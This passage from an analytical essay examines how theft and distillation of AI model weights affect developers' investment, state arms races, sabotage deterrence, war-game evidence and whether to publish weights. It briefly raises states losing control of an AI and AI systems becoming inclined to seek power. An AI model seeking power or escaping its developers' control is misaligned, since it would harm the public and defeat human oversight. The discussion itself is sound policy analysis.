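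This misses the possibility that worried Arrow. Customers may value a better model highly and still not pay its developer for it, because a free equivalent arrives before the developer has recovered its costs. How soon it arrives is therefore crucial. Suppose a model earns *M* a month after running costs while nobody else has anything as good, and *m* a month afterwards. If the developer can sell it for *T* months and is ahead for the first *L* of them, the model earns

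*M* × *L* + *m* × (*T* − *L*).

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and stays on sale for a year, earning $200 million a month while it is ahead and $50 million a month after that. It earns $1.35 billion with a five-month lead but only $900 million with a two-month lead, and it breaks even at about 2.7 months. These invented figures show how investment can look healthy while copying gets faster, then quite suddenly stop being worthwhile.

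How much a developer can earn after losing its lead depends on how much customers value having the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. One investor expected open models to end up with 95 percent of business queries, leaving 5 percent for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That 5 percent would still bring in slightly more revenue than the other 95 if customers paid twenty times as much per query for their hardest problems.

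Even with free weights, a provider still has to pay to run the model. In Ben Thompson's example in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, this costs a provider 50 cents for every dollar of revenue. A competitor with free weights and the same running costs could cut the price by at most half without losing money. The same limit would apply to a thief selling access to a stolen model.

Investors did react to Kimi K3. The Nasdaq share index fell 1.4 percent the day after the announcement, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an analyst who expected open models to put pressure on the leading companies' prices. But chipmakers' shares were among those that fell most, and investors had a reason besides copying to sell them, because K3 suggested that a company could build an excellent model with much less compute than American developers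 were buying. So we can't tell from the fall in share prices how much investors worried about copying.

### Why some companies give their models away

A company that publishes its model's weights is in much the same position as one whose model is certain to be stolen. There are now several explanations for why anyone would pay to train a model under those conditions, a question Peter Jordan could not answer.

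A shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it could not meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still planned to publish the weights later that month, which would let other companies serve the customers it could not. Ball also cites the shortage as a reason for China's open releases, and he blames it on American export controls. He adds that hardly anyone would pay for a Chinese model that was behind the frontier, as The Decoder reports. A company that could not have sold much access loses little revenue by publishing its weights.

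Lambert thinks Chinese developers began publishing their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially in Silicon Valley. The House Committee on Homeland Security sees a deliberate state strategy, in which public money covers the losses until foreign companies depend on Chinese models. Stout doubts that anyone can recover such losses by raising the price of something people have already downloaded. The committees reply, in effect, that developers have already begun to charge, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Both explanations for the publishing may be right, but for different years. Lambert knew of no public statement on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader before Xi Jinping endorsed it in July 2026, long after the companies had started publishing.

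Developers do invest in models that anyone can copy, but on a much smaller scale. Lambert estimates that the Chinese companies have raised orders of magnitude less capital than their American competitors. This is roughly what Arrow would have predicted, since he expected inventions that anyone can copy to attract some investment, but too little. However, Chinese companies also have access to fewer chips and less private capital, and their small budgets may be as much a reason they publish their models as a result of it.

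### What investors did in 2026

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, about ten weeks after the agencies' warning and four months after Kimi K3. It raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, and the share price rose 17 percent on the first day (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). The buyers knew that competitors had been harvesting Claude's answers and that a free model had come close to the frontier. Anthropic had also committed to spending more than $500 billion on compute and infrastructure, far more than it could justify if it expected to lose its customers as soon as somebody copied a model.

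This rules out the strongest form of premise 5, in which any substantial copying makes companies stop investing. It doesn't show that copying had no effect, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have raised if copying had been impossible. Demand for AI was also growing quickly and could have hidden a large loss. If copying had reduced Anthropic's compute budget by 3 percent, about the effect Png found for computer makers, the reduction in the second quarter of 2026 would have been roughly $170 million, which no outsider could detect in a quarterly bill of $5.6 billion.

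Investors may also have been paying for things that a copy of one model does not threaten. Anthropic has long-term contracts for chips, software that runs its models cheaply, and business customers who would have to rebuild their own systems to leave. Shareholders can tolerate a good deal of copying if they expect these to keep earning money, or if they expect to sell their shares to someone more optimistic.

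The larger difficulty is that distillation is a weaker form of copying than weight theft. A distiller normally has to wait until the developer sells access to a model, while a thief can take the whole model before release.

In the earlier example, a model with a five-month lead made a profit of $350 million. If a competitor could sell a stolen copy three months after the release, the profit would fall to $50 million. If the thief took the model early enough to start selling it on the same day as the developer, the developer would lose $400 million. Investors who would fund a model with a five-month lead might well refuse to fund one with no lead, and nothing that happened in 2026 tested this.

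## Whether better security makes an arms race worse

Protecting model weights could give states more reason to race if the prospect of theft discourages them from racing. In the payoff model used earlier, cutting each side's chance of theft from 80 percent to zero multiplies both the stake and each state's spending by five. But the payoff model leaves out what a rival might do if it can't steal the winner's AI model, such as bombing the data centre. It also leaves out the possibility of theft by criminals and the accidents that become more likely when the two states are closely matched.

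### What a rival does when it cannot steal

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a new Manhattan Project in which the United States would race to build artificial superintelligence before anyone else. They argue that racing is a bad idea even if its supporters are right to assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this.

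Espionage is one argument against a US project to build superintelligence. If foreign spies can steal the project's weights and research, rivals keep pace largely at American expense. If the spies can't get in, rivals may attack before the project is finished, because a superintelligence might leave them unable to retaliate with their nuclear weapons. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, could seem less dangerous to them than waiting.

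Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. First, rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but a project this large would show in its energy use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Third, rivals might expect to win and so see no need to attack, but this would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

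The earlier payoffs can show when a state would switch from spying to attacking. Having the model alongside its rival was worth 4 to a state, and facing a rival that had it alone was worth −10. If a trailing state has a chance *u* of stealing the model in time, waiting is worth

14*u* − 10.

Suppose an attack is worth −3 to the state on average, counting both the chance that it stops the project and the chance that it starts a war. The state then prefers to attack if its chance of stealing the model is below 50 percent, so security that cut this chance from 60 percent to 40 percent would lead it to attack instead of trying to steal the model. If war were much worse, so that an attack was worth −8, the state would attack only if its chance of stealing the model were below about 14 percent.

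All this depends heavily on superintelligence bringing decisive superiority. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improves gradually, other states can stay roughly level by developing their own systems. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. He argues that an attacker could not test such a complicated strike in advance, and that the defender could use decoys or keep its systems off outside networks. A state that can still retaliate has less reason to bomb a rival's data centre. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may attack anyway.

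Very tight security could also make an attack on an AI project more effective. Katzke and Futerman expect such security to concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single strike would do more damage.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they think the threat of attack could discourage states from seeking dominance through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. A state that races towards superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of it and leave them facing a dangerous AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has little to gain from starting one.

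A state's options against a rival's AI project include stealing the weights, secretly tampering with the training, hacking the data centres and, as a last resort, bombing them. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) only works if states remain vulnerable to one another, though its proponents still want developers to keep weights away from terrorists. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security therefore has to be strong enough to keep models from spreading beyond states, but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's progress. On RAND's scale, that means stopping criminal groups (SL3) but not the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5). The leading developers seem to be roughly at that level already.

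A developer that reached SL5 might then upset the balance, because its government could race without fear of sabotage. But some security measures protect only against theft. A physical limit on outgoing data, for example, slows down anyone copying the weights but does nothing to protect the power supply. Other measures, such as vetting staff, help against both theft and sabotage. A government that wanted to prevent theft but still leave its rivals able to stop a dangerous project could concentrate on the measures that protect only against theft.

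The more serious problem is that states may misjudge how far their rivals have got. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, deterrence needs clear red lines that states can monitor, such as a ban on training models with a certain level of hacking ability. Saboteurs could disrupt a large pre-training run relatively easily, but they might get no warning if a little post-training on an existing model were enough to cross the line. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

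Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the collection, thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because states would spend less time guessing. In the same collection, Miles Brundage considers speed itself dangerous because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security.

Successful spying reduces rivals' guesswork about a project's progress, which may be the best argument for leaving some gaps in security. But a rival can learn a lot about that progress without being able to copy the project's weights. Katzke and Futerman note that states can already watch the construction of large data centres from outside.

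In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence by sabotage to be temporary. They argue that chips and algorithms will keep improving, so threats of sabotage may eventually lead to escalation unless the rivals scale them back. They also worry that each state would want AI systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals, which might make those systems more inclined to seek power. Still, a race also risks escalation, and deterrence might give researchers more time to solve technical safety problems.

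### Theft in simulated races

Some evidence on how people respond to stolen weights comes from role-playing games. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The players usually formed four teams, representing the United States, China and technology companies from the two countries. Each turn, every team divided its research effort among projects and chose two policy actions, some of them secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice.

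Theft of weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the game. Late in the game, one side often led in AI research and the other in hacking, so the second stole from the first. Companies and governments sometimes lost their secrets even after combining their defences. Teams that had been ahead for most of the game discovered near the end that they had lost their lead.

A theft in the last turn could lead to further attacks or to negotiations. Sometimes nobody reacted, and both sides deployed their systems. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Theft was a common option throughout, so the chance to steal did not reliably keep players from attacking. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that poor security is one of the most likely triggers of war late in a race, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that good security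 makes a race worse.

However, the games are weak evidence on cause and effect. The designers made hacking power one of the resources teams could build up, so the frequent thefts partly reflect the rules. No group played a version without theft for comparison. The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves and wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans with an interest in AI.

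Katzke and Futerman cite these same games as evidence that a losing state would attack, so the two papers do not support the point independently. Planners can use such games to find moves they have overlooked, but not to estimate how likely a real government is to make them.

### Close races and accidents

Theft brings competitors closer together, and close competitors may take fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of

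capability − safety

wins, so a weaker team can make up for its weakness by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster. As in the later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The next table shows the risk of disaster their formulas give when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

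| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's capability, even its own | Every team knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The risk is higher in all four cases when the teams know how they compare, because a leader that finds a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues do not model theft, but it could affect everything in the table. Suppose that two hostile states know nothing about each other's progress, which gives a 50 percent risk of disaster. If both then expect to copy the winner's model, their enmity might fall to 0.5. If their spies also tell them how their progress compares, the risk falls to 42 percent. But if the stolen weights also help three other competitors join the race, the risk rises to 67 percent.

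Nick Bostrom has since made the related argument that developers who publish their work help competitors catch up, which can leave the leader less time to slow down for safety.

A leader that expects theft also has reason to use a new model quickly. In the earlier example of monthly theft attempts, a leader that spent six months testing would run a 26 percent risk of losing exclusive use, but only 6 percent with better security. The leader might also try to hide the whole project, so its rivals would have to guess at its progress and would perhaps assume it was far ahead.

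A secure lead helps only if the leader uses it to be careful. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

### Criminals and terrorists

Fearon thinks the main threat from AGI is the spread of destructive abilities to individuals and small groups, rather than war between great powers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI could help them make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The reasons for tolerating some theft between states do not apply to theft by individuals or small groups. A terrorist group with a copy of the model does not balance anyone's power and is hard to deter.

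Theft by a state can make theft by criminals more likely, because each new holder of the weights is another place to steal them from. If each holder independently has a 10 percent chance a year of losing the weights to criminals, the chance of at least one such theft in a year is 10 percent with one holder, 19 percent with two and 27 percent with three. A government that stole the weights might also guard them less carefully than the developer did.

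Security against criminals therefore does little to worsen the arms race. It is harder to decide whether developers should also try to keep out the most capable states, but even there, each state that fails to get a copy is one fewer that could let it leak or be stolen.

### Withholding a model or publishing it

If spreading a model calms a race, a developer could spread it to everyone by publishing the weights. Unlike a secret theft, publication would also help people who defend computer systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes the choice of whether to publish a model that could help both attackers and defenders. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign intelligence services, can steal or distill a private model or find a substitute, but many defenders, such as small groups that maintain widely used software, cannot.

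In the main example, whose numbers are illustrative, adversaries need an average of 1.05 years to get a substitute and defenders need 1.43 years. If the average wait is *w* years, the chance of having a substitute after *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/*w*).

After one year, the chance is about 61 percent for adversaries and 50 percent for defenders. Publishing the model at the start would have raised both to 100 percent, so defenders gain 50 percentage points from publication and adversaries gain about 39. But opportunistic criminals may gain the most, because they have hardly any other way to get such a model.

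Commey compares four policies by their total benefits and harms. The developer can keep permanent control of the model, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it immediately with built-in safeguards, or publish it with minimal restrictions. In the main example, a head start for defenders does best and immediate publication with safeguards is a close second. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent, a head start in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent.

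These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend strongly on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, permanent control was best in 32.3 percent of cases, almost as many as publication with safeguards. The direction of the effects is more informative. Permanent control was best about twice as often in the quarter of cases where adversaries were slowest to find a substitute as in the quarter where they were fastest.

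Better security slows adversaries down, which strengthens the case for withholding a model and also makes a head start for selected defenders more useful. With the main example's figures, defenders given a one-year head start have a 70 percent chance of putting protection in place before adversaries get a substitute. If better security doubled the adversaries' average wait, that chance would rise to about 80 percent. In another of Commey's examples, where defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months, the chance is 11 percent.

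In the extreme case, where a hostile state already has the model or an equally good one, keeping the weights private does nothing to limit that state and deprives defenders of a useful tool. A developer might still withhold the model to keep it from criminals. This reasoning applies only to a model that has already been trained, so it does not show whether publishing the weights would make anyone less willing to pay for the next one.

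### Restraint and sharing by agreement

Rivals could also agree not to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a race to superintelligence is as dangerous as they think, each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt described earlier. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race between them is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0, assuming that their printed table has swapped these two values by mistake. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

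10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. States would then need only rough checks on each other. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50 percent.

If these checks are thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping its promises, they may also reveal its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because building it would take unusually large data centres that inspectors could tell apart from ordinary ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work on arms control they rely on, are less hopeful. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead form an "AI cartel"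 to make military systems recognisable, for instance by giving them distinct hardware.

Protecting the weights well could make inspections easier to accept. A government has less to fear from letting foreign inspectors into a data centre if they can't leave with the model.

The leader could also offer something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a race in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The bargain resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power.

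Paying the other state to stay out may not work. Suppose the leader promises $10 billion a year. After a few years, the other state would be too far behind to win even if it started racing again, so the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The other state foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader instead makes a single large payment in advance, the other state can take the money and race anyway. Sharing discoveries keeps the trailing state close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise. *The IAEA Solution* also finds that such a deal can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

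When the rewards for coming first are high, a deal is possible only if the gap between the leading and trailing states is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead can ignore the threat of a race and has no need to share anything. If the two are almost level, the trailing state has a good chance of winning and would give up too much by making a deal. Theft could therefore help an agreement by bringing a distant rival close enough for the leader to take it seriously, or hinder one by bringing a rival that was willing to bargain so close that it would rather race.

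Sharing also has risks. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a lively debate over whether the nuclear bargain has done more harm than good. But a leader that shares by agreement can at least choose what to hand over, perhaps medical research or methods for making AI safer, and can stop if the other side cheats. A rival that steals the model gets the model itself without making any commitments. Good security also strengthens the leader's position in negotiations, because a rival has little reason to make concessions for discoveries it can steal.
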